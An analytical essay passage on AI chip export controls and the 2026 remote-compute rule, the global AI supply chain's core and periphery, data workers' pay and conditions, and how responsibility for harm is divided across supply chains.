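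- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what its American customers have received.
- The seller has to list any remote users in China and seven other places, or with a parent company there.

However, the presumption of refusal still applied to Chinese companies outside China. Alibaba would therefore be more likely to get an H200 licence for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Johor, whereas the 2022 rules had disqualified buyers for being in China.

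A Chinese company couldn't buy the best chips for its own building in Johor, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean operator that had bought them legally. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with this. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. It also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

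Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the new control works. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or the other listed places. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 this is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

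$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

This is a small amount of compute by the standards of 2026, when Anthropic could rent the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in one deal. But DeepSeek used only about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, and 760 similar chips could repeat that run in about five months.

A cluster of 760 H100s draws only about one megawatt, too little for anyone to pick it out from outside among Malaysia's data centres, so enforcement at this scale depends on what operators know and report about their customers. The rule adds together the compute in linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the threshold simply by spreading a Chinese customer's chips across several of its sites. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators would seem to stay under it, although it would struggle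 to use them for a single training run.

The second part of the rule is based on location. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the United States considers likely places for chips to be diverted. But American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Johor without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The same article reports possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on what they sell to the United States.

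| In force from | What the rule looks at | A sale it catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Where the chip goes | To a data centre in Shanghai |
| November 2023 | Where the buyer's parent company is based | To a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor |
| November 2026 | Where the remote user's parent company is based | To a Malaysian operator that rents to a Chinese company |

Over four years, the rules went from counting chips by location to counting them by user. Each new test was added to the earlier ones, and the newest is the hardest to apply because customs officers can check where chips are shipped, but only the operator knows who uses them. The operator may also have to know what those users are doing, because the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media, and these can run on the same chips as a chatbot. Washington can also learn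 from reports about customers who computes what in Southeast Asia, so the rule creates a panopticon effect as well as a chokepoint.

The November rule is easier to defend legally than the June order against Anthropic, which treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The rule controls chips, and nobody disputes that shipping a chip abroad is an export. Its legal basis is weaker for chips that are already abroad. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about these earlier arrangements contestable. The threat will work best on operators that plan to buy more Nvidia chips, since those that already have enough have less to lose.

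### Have the controls held China back?

Smuggling has made a noticeable but limited difference. Chinese companies had about a million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimated 100,000 chips smuggled in 2024 might have added roughly a tenth, if they were all as fast as an H100.

Rented compute may matter more, though nobody has published a good total. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre, and that Asian operators were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The drop is consistent with many Chinese customers being about to leave, but rental prices also fall for other reasons,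 such as new supply.

The best Chinese models were close behind American ones throughout this period. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

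One reading is that the controls have failed. After four years of restrictions, Chinese developers were only a few months behind and had learned to make better use of limited computing power. On 23 November the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. If developers can make up for missing chips with better methods, controlling the supply chain is a less effective way to govern AI than Sastry and colleagues hoped.

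The other reading is that the controls had never effectively applied until now. Chinese companies kept the gap small by renting American chips abroad and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In that case, the small gap reflects how much access they still had, and is little evidence of what would happen if they lost it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* takes this view, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

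The best evidence for it comes from the companies. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If the frontier moves steadily and each new Moonshot model is three months behind it at launch, then with a release every six months, the company's latest model is three to nine months behind, or six on average. With a release every twelve months, it is three to fifteen months behind, or nine on average. The average gap grows by half, although each model is still only three months behind at launch.

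The calculation is also a reason for some caution about the three-month figure, since Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro about six weeks after its release, when the gap was probably near its smallest.

Z.AI's troubles are harder to interpret. It had planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, in November. One person told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, developed those safeguards. Someone who saw only that Chinese models were arriving later could easily credit the chip controls with a delay that the safeguards had partly caused.

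The second reading seems more likely to be right about the next year, because it explains both the small gap and the companies' alarm. But most of the evidence is predictions from unnamed people, whose employers may want Washington to think the rule is too harsh. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get licences, so much of the rented compute may still be running. If Moonshot loses its rented compute and still releases a competitive model by the summer, the first reading will seem much more plausible.

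We also cannot observe how China would have fared without the controls. A three-month gap might have disappeared or even become a Chinese lead. It might also have stayed the same, with Chinese companies still buying nearly everything from Nvidia.

### The costs that advocates concede

Sastry and colleagues devote a section of their paper to the risks of governing compute. They warn of a threat to privacy, because people now use computing in almost everything they do, and a government that can see what runs in data centres might see much more than AI development. They also warn that a regulator that collects details of training runs and data-centre security would attract spies, and that leaks could spread the technology it was trying to contain. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and developing methods that reveal only what a regulator needs to know.

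The paper treats concentrated power as the most serious drawback of governing compute. Whoever can allocate compute, or switch it off, controls something that businesses and political life increasingly depend on. Governments could use that power against their critics. Large companies might also persuade officials to write rules that keep smaller rivals out, a warning that carries some weight in a paper with five authors from OpenAI. Better design wouldn't fully solve this, because the approach works best when there are few suppliers. If a government broke up Nvidia's dominance, chips would become cheaper, but the government would lose some of its control over compute.

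The exemption for American companies in the November rule shows how easily safety, security and commercial advantage get mixed. It has a security rationale, since the US government can punish Microsoft more easily than a Malaysian operator if chips go missing. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage in five countries that are trying to build their own cloud companies.

The third drawback is that those who are cut off will look for substitutes. Sastry and colleagues say in a footnote that export controls encourage the targeted country to develop its own chips and reduce the income of chip companies in democracies. Something like this happened in China, where Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power by the end of 2025. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls are not the only cause, but they gave Huawei customers who would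 otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

In an older example from Farrell and Newman, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables before the First World War and planned to use them against its enemies. Germany put its effort into wireless instead. Chips may take longer to replace than cables did, because a substitute needs its own design, machines, factories and memory. But each time Washington uses the chokepoint, Chinese companies have more reason to pay for developing that substitute.

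## Does the AI industry have a core and a periphery?

World-systems theorists are less interested in who can cut others off from a supply chain than in who earns the high profits along it, and whether those profits depend on badly paid work elsewhere. Identifying chokepoints is therefore not enough to separate core from periphery. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines and Chinese gallium are both chokepoints, but one of the machines can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium.

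A full answer would need data on the profits and wages at every step, but the available evidence is much patchier. It comes mainly from a map of deals between companies and from field research among people who prepare data for AI, and the two hardly overlap.

### A map of who deals with whom

Cen and colleagues built their map from Google search results. For each of 36 model providers and each month since November 2022, a program searched for news of partnerships, investments and similar deals. A language model then read the pages and listed the relationships it found, such as Amazon investing in Anthropic. The team checked a sample of 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, found one mistake and could not verify the other four. After they removed individual people, rivalries and rarely mentioned names, the map had 4,520 actors and 37,472 relationships.

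Google had the most established ties, 1,345, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The team used several measures of how unequally ties are distributed among companies. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every company has the same number of ties, and close to 1 if a few have nearly all of them. The team also applied the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which Akimitsu used for market shares, to shares of ties, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same score.

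| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Held by the top 10% | Equal companies with the same HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ties between companies | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38 |

About 370 of the 3,677 companies therefore hold 80% of the ties, and compute is the most concentrated layer on every measure. The team also says that concentration is rising, but its measures give mixed results. The Gini coefficient and the top 10%'s share have risen since late 2023. The equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which suggests less concentration.

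All of these figures count ties, not money. A tie counts once for each month it appears in the news, so the figures also depend on press coverage. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, while a ten-year supply contract may count only once if the press never mentions it again.

Starting from 36 names also makes the network look more concentrated. Suppose every tie in the data involved exactly one of the 36. Each tie has two ends, so the 36 would hold half of all the ends, even though they are only about 1% of the companies. The search probably can't explain everything, however. If the 36 shared their half equally, and the rest were spread thinly over everyone else, the score would be equivalent to about

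$$\frac{1}{36 \times (0.5/36)^2} = 144$$

equal companies. The real figure is 51, so ties are very unequal even among the companies where the search began. Google has more than six times as many as xAI.

### Upstream and downstream

The team also wanted to know who supplies whom. It used SpringRank, a method that gives every actor a height. Imagine each supply relationship as a spring that tries to hold the supplier exactly one step above the customer. The method looks for the heights $s$ that strain the springs least, by minimising

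$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j - 1)^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of ties in which *i* supplies *j*. If a chipmaker supplies a cloud company and the cloud company supplies a model developer, the chipmaker ends up two steps above the developer. If the developer also supplies the chipmaker, completing a circle, all three end up level.

Among actors with at least 50 ties, TSMC had the highest score, 1.60. The next five were Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom, which all provide chips or computing power. The United States (−0.79) and India (−0.74) scored lowest, followed by US federal agencies, the US military and Uber. The two countries' entries represent their governments as customers, not the size of their AI industries. The US government is about as far downstream as any actor in a network full of American suppliers, which is hard to show in a national ranking.

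The network has clusters of actors that deal mostly with the same partners. Some clusters are based on geography and others on products, but 55.4% of ties run between clusters. One cluster contains the United States along with DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, probably because American restrictions on Chinese companies count as ties. Even these companies are not cut off from American suppliers. In late 2025 ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it was allowed to buy them.

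### Why the centre of a network may not be a core

A company can have many ties without being especially profitable. World-systems analysts count production as core when something keeps competitors out and profits high. ASML fits this description better than almost any other company, yet it is not among the 15 best-connected actors on the map or the six highest in SpringRank. It has only a handful of customers because so few companies can use its machines. IREN and GMI Cloud rank close behind TSMC, but they rent out computing power, a business that many companies have entered.

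A high SpringRank score is an even worse sign of core status than a large number of ties. Raw materials come at the start of a supply chain, so SpringRank would tend to put a cobalt mine above TSMC. Supplying everyone else with something basic would put the mine at the top of the ranking, but it is also why dependency theorists often found such mines in the periphery.

Profit margins are a more direct guide. A company's gross margin is the share of its sales left after the cost of producing what it sold. Nvidia's was about 75% in its 2025 financial year. In 2024, TSMC's was about 56% and ASML's about 51%. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles many AI servers, had a gross margin of about 6% that year. Nvidia, TSMC and Foxconn all work on the same server, but Foxconn has many more competitors that could do its part.

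Model developers are harder to place. Timcke's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* notes that companies like OpenAI have run at large losses while investors valued them at hundreds of billions of dollars. An unprofitable company fits poorly in the core by Wallerstein's definition, however well connected it is. Its investors are betting that few rivals will keep up and that core profits will come later.

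### The dual footprint

In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, the sociologist Paola Tubaro studies the other end of the chain, the places that supply AI with minerals and data work. The "dual footprint" is the pressure that AI puts on both nature and people in those places. Tubaro uses published research and official statistics to trace these supplies from two countries, and finds that the same places often export both.

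Argentina has about a fifth of the world's lithium resources and is the fourth-largest producer, with the United States among its main customers. It mostly sells the lithium raw, because economic instability has discouraged investors from building processing plants there. The country had 28 social conflicts over mining in 2022. Many Argentines also do data work for American clients through online platforms, because it pays in dollars. They tend to be graduates in their twenties and thirties whose main jobs provide the social protection that the platforms don't.

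Madagascar is much poorer. A joint venture between a Japanese and a South Korean company mines nickel and cobalt at Ambatovy, one of the largest foreign investments in sub-Saharan Africa. Japan, South Korea and other East Asian countries took about two thirds of Madagascar's nickel exports in 2023 and almost half of its cobalt. In 2021 mining produced 32% of the country's exports but only about 1% of government revenue. Most of the data work is done for clients in France, which ruled Madagascar until 1960. Pay is low for the capital, Antananarivo, so many younger workers live with their parents.

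Tubaro concludes that data workers' main employers in Argentina, and their families in Madagascar, cover part of what AI companies should pay. Wallerstein made a similar argument about households in the periphery, where an employer could pay less than a living wage because relatives grew food or earned money in other ways. The argument is more convincing for Madagascar, where data work is often a graduate's only job. An Argentine engineer who labels images in the evening may simply want dollars, and would have a main job even without this work.

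The mineral half of the footprint has a different problem, which is that nobody has worked out how much Argentine lithium ends up in anything to do with AI. Most of the world's lithium goes into batteries, above all for electric cars. One estimate that Tubaro cites suggests that AI's share may be small. Running a generative AI service for a year took minerals equivalent to making 5,659 smartphones, while manufacturers sell more than a billion phones a year. The AI industry is much bigger than one service and is growing fast, but Argentina and Madagascar would probably export much the same minerals without it. Their position shows how the world economy treats countries that sell raw materials, but it is weaker evidence that AI has created a mining periphery of its own.

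### Pay and conditions in data work

Data work is much more closely linked to AI. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed comparison, based on surveys of workers in four countries between 2018 and 2023 and long interviews with some of them.

| | Venezuela | Brazil | Madagascar | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
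| Questionnaires | 283 | 477 | 296 | 909 |
| Source of work | International platforms | International platforms | Local companies with French clients | A French platform |
| Most common sex | Men | Women | Men | Women |
| Role of the income | Main income for three quarters | Only income for about a third | Usually a full-time job | Extra income for over two thirds |

Many of the workers were skilled. Three quarters of those in Madagascar had been through higher education, as had more than half of the Venezuelans, often in engineering or computing. They did the work because they lacked better options, for reasons that differed between countries. In Venezuela, an economic collapse had made even badly paid online tasks more attractive than local wages. In Brazil and France, the work attracted people on the edge of the labour market, especially women with children. More than one in five of the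 French workers lived below the poverty line.

Pay for data work is low everywhere. In 2021 the International Labour Organization estimated, in figures cited by Casilli and colleagues, that data work on platforms paid an average of $3.30 an hour, against $7.60 for online freelancers such as designers and programmers. Some tasks pay far less. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) found in *Where does AI come from?* that Venezuelans were solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for between $0.50 and $1.50 per thousand. Someone who needed ten seconds for each would earn between 18 and 54 cents an hour. A set of selfies for training face recognition paid $3 to $5, but the workers worried about what else might happen to the pictures.

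Conditions also depend on how people get the work. In Madagascar, workers have an office, colleagues and an employment contract, though the contracts are often short-term and about half of the pay is a performance bonus. Venezuelans work from home with old computers and frequent power cuts, and earn nothing for tasks the client rejects. They also have to convert their online earnings into local currency, sometimes on the black market.

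The two studies share much of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also recruited many respondents through particular platforms, so these workers may not be typical of their countries. The fieldwork ended in 2023, and since then some developers have wanted more specialised work that tends to pay better, such as checking a model's answers in law or medicine. The studies are probably a better guide to why pay differs between countries than to what an average data worker earns now.

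### How lead firms set the terms without owning their suppliers

A French AI company can decide much of what happens in the Antananarivo office where people label its data, even though it doesn't own the office. Research on value chains has terms for this kind of control. In *The governance of global value chains* (2005), Gary Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon distinguished five ways for a lead firm, the company that organises a chain, to deal with its suppliers. The choice depends on how complex the order is, whether written instructions can fully specify it, and how capable the suppliers are.

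| Type | The order | Suppliers | An example from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market | Simple and easy to specify | Capable and easy to replace | Buying solved captchas on a platform |
| Modular | Complex, but the buyer can specify it in full | Capable | Sending a finished chip design to a factory |
| Relational | Complex and hard to write down | Capable | ASML and chipmakers developing a new machine |
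| Captive | Complex, with detailed instructions | Weak and dependent on the buyer | A small labelling company with one large French client |
| Hierarchy | Complex and hard to write down | Nobody outside is good enough | Google designing AI chips in-house |

Data work can fall under several of these types, and Tubaro and colleagues found that the type often depends on the task. Companies tend to use open platforms to collect or label large amounts of simple data. When the data are confidential, or the work is checking a finished product, they prefer suppliers they know and can supervise. Clients can have good reason to want discretion. For example, French shops had installed "smart" cameras that supposedly detected shoplifters automatically, but people on the outskirts of Antananarivo were watching the video and raising the alarms.

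The lead firm may be several companies away from the worker. For example, one person in France checked whether an American technology company's voice assistant had understood its users. The company used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and had a Spanish subcontractor do the hiring, while a contractor in Italy managed the daily work. The American company set the standard the worker had to meet, but nobody in this chain would have called it the employer.

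Gereffi's types fit data work imperfectly. In his scheme, neither side of a market has much power over the other, because both can go elsewhere. A client who buys solved captchas can go elsewhere, but a Venezuelan who needs the money for food and competes with workers around the world hardly can. A platform once limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly because it thought their work was poor. The interviewed workers could do little except work faster or disguise their location.

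The captive type raises another problem because the scheme treats suppliers' weakness as an existing condition that the lead firm has to deal with. In Madagascar, clients helped keep suppliers weak by retaining control of the production process or giving middle management to more experienced contractors in North Africa, which left local graduates few chances to learn how to run a project. A researcher who measured only the suppliers' skills might conclude that they deserved their place in the chain.

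AI developers also have control downstream, over the companies that use their models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* observes that most studies of AI value chains look at how developers build a model and neglect governance. It treats the free release of a model, such as Meta's Llama, as another kind of relationship between firms. A company that builds on Llama pays no fee and can adapt the model, but Meta sets the licence terms. The company has more freedom than one that rents access to a closed model, and certainly more than the labelling company in Antananarivo.

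### World-systems readings of AI

Several writers have recently applied world-systems theory to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Global Inequality*, a conference paper from August 2026, argues that AI reorganises the relationship between core and periphery but does not overcome it. In the fullest account, Timcke of the University of Johannesburg describes an industry in which American companies design the chips and control the models, while workers in South-East Asia assemble hardware, Africans and Latin Americans mine the metals, and Kenyans label data for $1 to $2 an hour. Timcke calls the data labelling "extreme unequal exchange". People who write in Swahili or Yoruba also supply training data without payment, and may later pay for translation services built on it.

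Timcke adds an argument from Arrighi, who thought that a leading power in decline shifts its money from production into finance. Private investment in AI reached $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, while the leading developers were still making losses. To Timcke, this looks like the late phase of American leadership. Some of the article's calculations are out of date even by its own figures, since it reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by mid-2026 but later bases its argument on revenue of $5 billion. As Timcke concedes, the data centres are real productive assets, so the boom only partly fits Arrighi's pattern.

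The claim about unequal exchange is easier to check against numbers. Low pay beside a valuable product doesn't prove that the value came from the low pay. One industry estimate put the market for data services at $3.77 billion in 2024. Assume that all of this money went to workers at $3.30 an hour, and that AI companies had to pay $15 instead. The bill would rise to

$$3.77 \times \frac{15}{3.30} \approx 17 \text{ billion dollars}$$

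which is about 5% of the private investment in AI the next year. So better pay would make an enormous difference to the workers, but cheap data work can't be the main source of the industry's wealth. O'Brien's objection to colonial plunder as an explanation of European growth had the same form, and so does the possible reply. A small input can be essential. ImageNet, the collection of 14 million labelled pictures behind the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, needed more than 50,000 people to label it, and developers might have built far fewer such collections at higher wages.

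*Revisiting World-Systems Theory in the Age of Dual-Core Competition* (Lyu, 2026) describes the United States and China as competing cores of unequal power. Their rivalry gives other countries room to bargain, but mostly where it weakens control over the chokepoints in trade, finance and technical standards. Any gain is unlikely to last if the technology still depends on a core country's capital and rules. The article relies on existing studies, mostly about trade and digital currencies, and mentions AI only in passing.

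Malaysia's data centres still fit the argument quite well. The country gained from both sides until the American rule of November 2026, which works because the chips are American.

For now, China looks more like a very large semi-peripheral country than a second core in AI. It buys advanced chips from the core when it can, while workers in a suburb of Cairo check the pictures from Chinese face-recognition cameras. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, and Timcke thinks China is unlikely to replace the United States as the leading power in the medium term. Timcke also notes that Chinese cities issue vouchers covering 30% to 60% of the cost of training a model, so the government is clearly trying to change this.

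### Ties that don't follow the old empires

Data work for AI only partly follows old colonial ties. Casilli and colleagues combined their own results with earlier studies and found that Venezuelans and Brazilians work mainly for clients in North America, rather than in Spain or Portugal, their former colonial rulers. The Philippines and India also supply the United States, which ruled the Philippines but not India. African data work goes to Europe, often through managers in Morocco and Tunisia, but some now goes to the Gulf and China. Madagascar's work for France most closely repeats the colonial tie.

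This counts against the phrase "digital colonialism" if the phrase means that the same countries exploit the same colonies. It counts less against Wallerstein, who expected particular ties to change while the hierarchy survived. A better test would be whether countries that start with labelling move on to better-paid parts of the chain. Casilli and colleagues suggest measuring a country's ratio of well-paid technology workers to data workers, which could help test this. If Madagascar's ratio rose steadily over ten years, the idea that its place in the chain holds it down would look weaker. The measure is imperfect because a country could have many well-paid engineers who all work for foreign companies.

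France and the United States also have data workers. An estimated 260,000 people in France had done such tasks by 2019. This complicates classifying whole countries as core or periphery, but it isn't a problem for a theory that classifies kinds of production. Someone in Lyon who tags pictures in the evening does peripheral work in a core country, much as Frank found satellites inside Brazil.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and the Gulf states are harder to place:

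- Taiwan has one of the most profitable and best-protected steps in the chain at TSMC, and a low-margin one at Foxconn. It also depends on the United States for weapons, and American export rules reach into its factories.
- The Netherlands is a core country by any economic measure, but its government gave way to American pressure over ASML's exports.
- The Gulf states have capital and energy but no leading chipmaker. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped to found the investment firm MGX, which put money into OpenAI, and OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

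Cardoso and Faletto's distinction between periphery and dependence is useful for describing Taiwan and the Netherlands. Neither TSMC nor ASML does peripheral work, but both countries are dependent in one respect, since another government can limit what these firms sell and to whom. This suggests that world-systems analysts need to ask about profit and control separately, because the two don't always go together.

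The Gulf states don't fit well in either the core or the periphery. They are rich because they sell oil, a raw material, and they use the money to buy shares in companies that do core work. Wallerstein used "semi-peripheral" for countries with middling wages and profit margins, and the term would explain nothing if it also covered very rich countries with unusual economies.

### Where the chain begins depends on who cuts it

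The corporate map and the field research differ so much partly because of how the researchers collected their data. Cen and colleagues searched in English, from San Francisco, starting from model providers. Scale AI appears on the map because it sells data to OpenAI and Google, but the people who produce that data do not, because the map leaves out individuals. The search would probably also miss an informal business run from a living room in Antananarivo, which is unlikely to issue press releases. The finding that data is the least concentrated layer therefore covers the companies that trade in data but not the workers who produce it. The classification also omits minerals, although it has 14 layers ranging from capital and hardware to talent.

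The team acknowledges most of these limits. Adding labelling and mining companies to the starting list and searching in French and Spanish could reduce some of them, but someone would still have to go to Antananarivo to find out what people earn there.

A chain that covers only compute has a deeper version of this problem, because it leaves out miners and data workers by definition. Its defenders can fairly answer that every chain has to start somewhere. Hopkins and Wallerstein wanted to include the food that the cotton pickers ate, and a researcher who took that literally could keep adding inputs forever. An official who wants to know whether a Chinese company can get 10,000 chips does not need to study the people who label the company's data.

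However, Sastry and colleagues recommended compute partly because it has few suppliers and newcomers can't easily join them, and those features almost define a core process. Data work got a low rating for concentration, and its suppliers are easy to replace, which is why it pays so badly. A researcher who keeps only the steps with few suppliers will therefore tend to keep the core and lose the periphery. The remaining chain then looks like powerful companies in rich countries that depend on one another, with no one in a weaker position.

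Chokepoints in the supply chain are not always in the core. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three quarters of the world's cobalt but is still one of the poorest countries. Foreign companies run most of its largest mines, and much of the refining takes place in China. Analysts would place Congo near TSMC if they looked only at market share, and would leave it out altogether if they started the supply chain with ASML's machines.

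## Who is responsible when the whole chain produces the harm?

Hart's distinction between causal and liability responsibility shows that causing a harm and having to answer for it are different things. Explaining a data worker's low pay in Madagascar by how the world economy works therefore doesn't by itself excuse everyone involved. Her employer can say that its French client sets the price, and the client can say that its competitors pay no more. Both may be right, and either could still have to answer for what she earns.

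The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a version of this difficulty "the problem of many hands". His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) discusses governments, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one official responsible. Thompson thought that assigning responsibility by rank, or to the group as a whole, distorted it. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and how voluntarily they had acted.

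The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void from fragmented responsibility. In a responsibility void, people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, several people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome.

Take the chatbot that gave a patient in São Paulo the wrong dose. Suppose that each answer passes through four components from four companies, and that each company promised 98% accuracy and delivers it. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the share of correct answers is

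$$0.98^4 \approx 0.92$$

About eight answers in a hundred are wrong, although every supplier kept its promise. Whoever decided to launch the service without testing the four parts together may well be responsible, so this may not be a responsibility void, even though it looks like one. If one supplier also knew that its component confused milligrams with micrograms and didn't say so, responsibility is fragmented between that supplier and whoever launched the service.

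### What companies in the chain can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that renting AI over the internet has changed the problem of accountability. Software companies used to assemble components into their own products, but many components now stay on other companies' servers, where their owners can change them at any time. One company sold universities exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's face recognition. If a service like that works badly for some groups of people, the universities inherit the fault and may not know its source.

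Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those firms deal with, but little beyond that. A good risk assessment requires knowing both how a model was made and how people use it, and often no single company knows both.

The law can also place responsibility on the wrong company. EU data protection law puts most duties on the "controller" of personal data and fewer on a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. A small business that uses a large provider's AI service will probably count as the controller, even though it had to accept the provider's standard contract and can't see how the model works. The draft AI Act had a similar flaw. A business that put a general model to a new use could have become responsible for how another company had trained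 it. The final Act partly fixes this by giving developers of general-purpose models their own duties. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the companies behind the tools that AI agents use often fall outside the Act's main categories, however much an agent depends on those tools.

Some companies in the chain can still be responsible for the harm, and some more than others. Cobbe and colleagues would focus on the companies whose work affects the outcome, and on the few large providers that appear in many chains. A company that only stores the health app's files would not have to answer for the wrong dose. Their paper analyses how such chains work and doesn't measure how often injured people fail to find anyone to hold responsible.

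### What developers think is their job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. Most accepted that AI could do harm but tended to think that preventing it was someone else's job. One person near the start of the chain compared the work to making the equipment that makes pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. An engineer in the middle, who built machine-translation demos, thought the client who put a service into use was ultimately responsible. Towards the end of the chain, a technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality software to the defence industry was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

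Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that engineers can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity is usually good engineering, but it also encourages people to treat ethics as a separate part that belongs to another team. Some teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors.

The interviews also suggest that developers have more control than many of them think. One engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but the software would have reported workers who took breaks. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. The study had 27 participants, some recruited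 through existing contacts, so it can't show how common either attitude is.

Widder and Nafus suggest, among other remedies, that customers ask suppliers awkward questions, such as whether the people who labelled the data earned a fair wage. Buyers of physical goods already do this.

Later work has mostly described the problem in more detail. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records let each company blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which it says accountability for AI cannot be achieved, including the spread of work across supply chains. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) instead proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

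Regulators can sometimes assign responsibility for a harm that several parties in a supply chain helped produce. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. A political consultant had commissioned the recording, another person had made it with a commercial voice generator, and Lingo Telecom had transmitted the calls. The US communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million and Lingo $1 million without first having to work out each party's exact share of the responsibility.

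### Young's two models of responsibility

The robocall case was fairly easy because somebody had broken a rule, but low pay for data work is often legal. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares OpenAI with Nike. OpenAI disclaimed responsibility for badly paid data labellers because a subcontractor had hired them, and Nike once said much the same about the factories that made its shoes.

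The American philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her account of responsibility with such factories in mind. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an American importer. The importer dealt with a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor. The contractor used smaller factories, which gave some of the work to people in their homes. The workers' wages often came to less than 6% of the retail price. A factory owner could plausibly say that paying more would mean losing the order.

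Young uses the term "liability model" for finding the person or company whose voluntary actions caused a harm and blaming or charging them for it. She wanted to keep this model for managers who beat workers or break labour law. But punishing them doesn't change the competition that keeps wages low, and she expected two new factories to open for each one that closed.

Her social connection model therefore adds a second kind of responsibility. Everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process has a duty to help change it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm back to them. Finding one party guilty doesn't excuse the others, and normal business practice is open to question too, not only departures from it. This shared duty is mainly about the future, and people can fulfil it only by acting together.

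Young's 2005 essay left open how much each participant should do, apart from saying that those with more power have more responsibility. Her book *Responsibility for Justice*, published after her death, gave four criteria. Applied to the pay of a data worker in Antananarivo, they might work like this:

- *Power* is the ability to influence the process. The French client has a good deal of it, because it sets the price and often the working methods, and could write a minimum hourly wage into its contracts.
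- *Privilege* means benefiting from the arrangement. The client's investors and well-paid engineers could give up part of their gain without much hardship.
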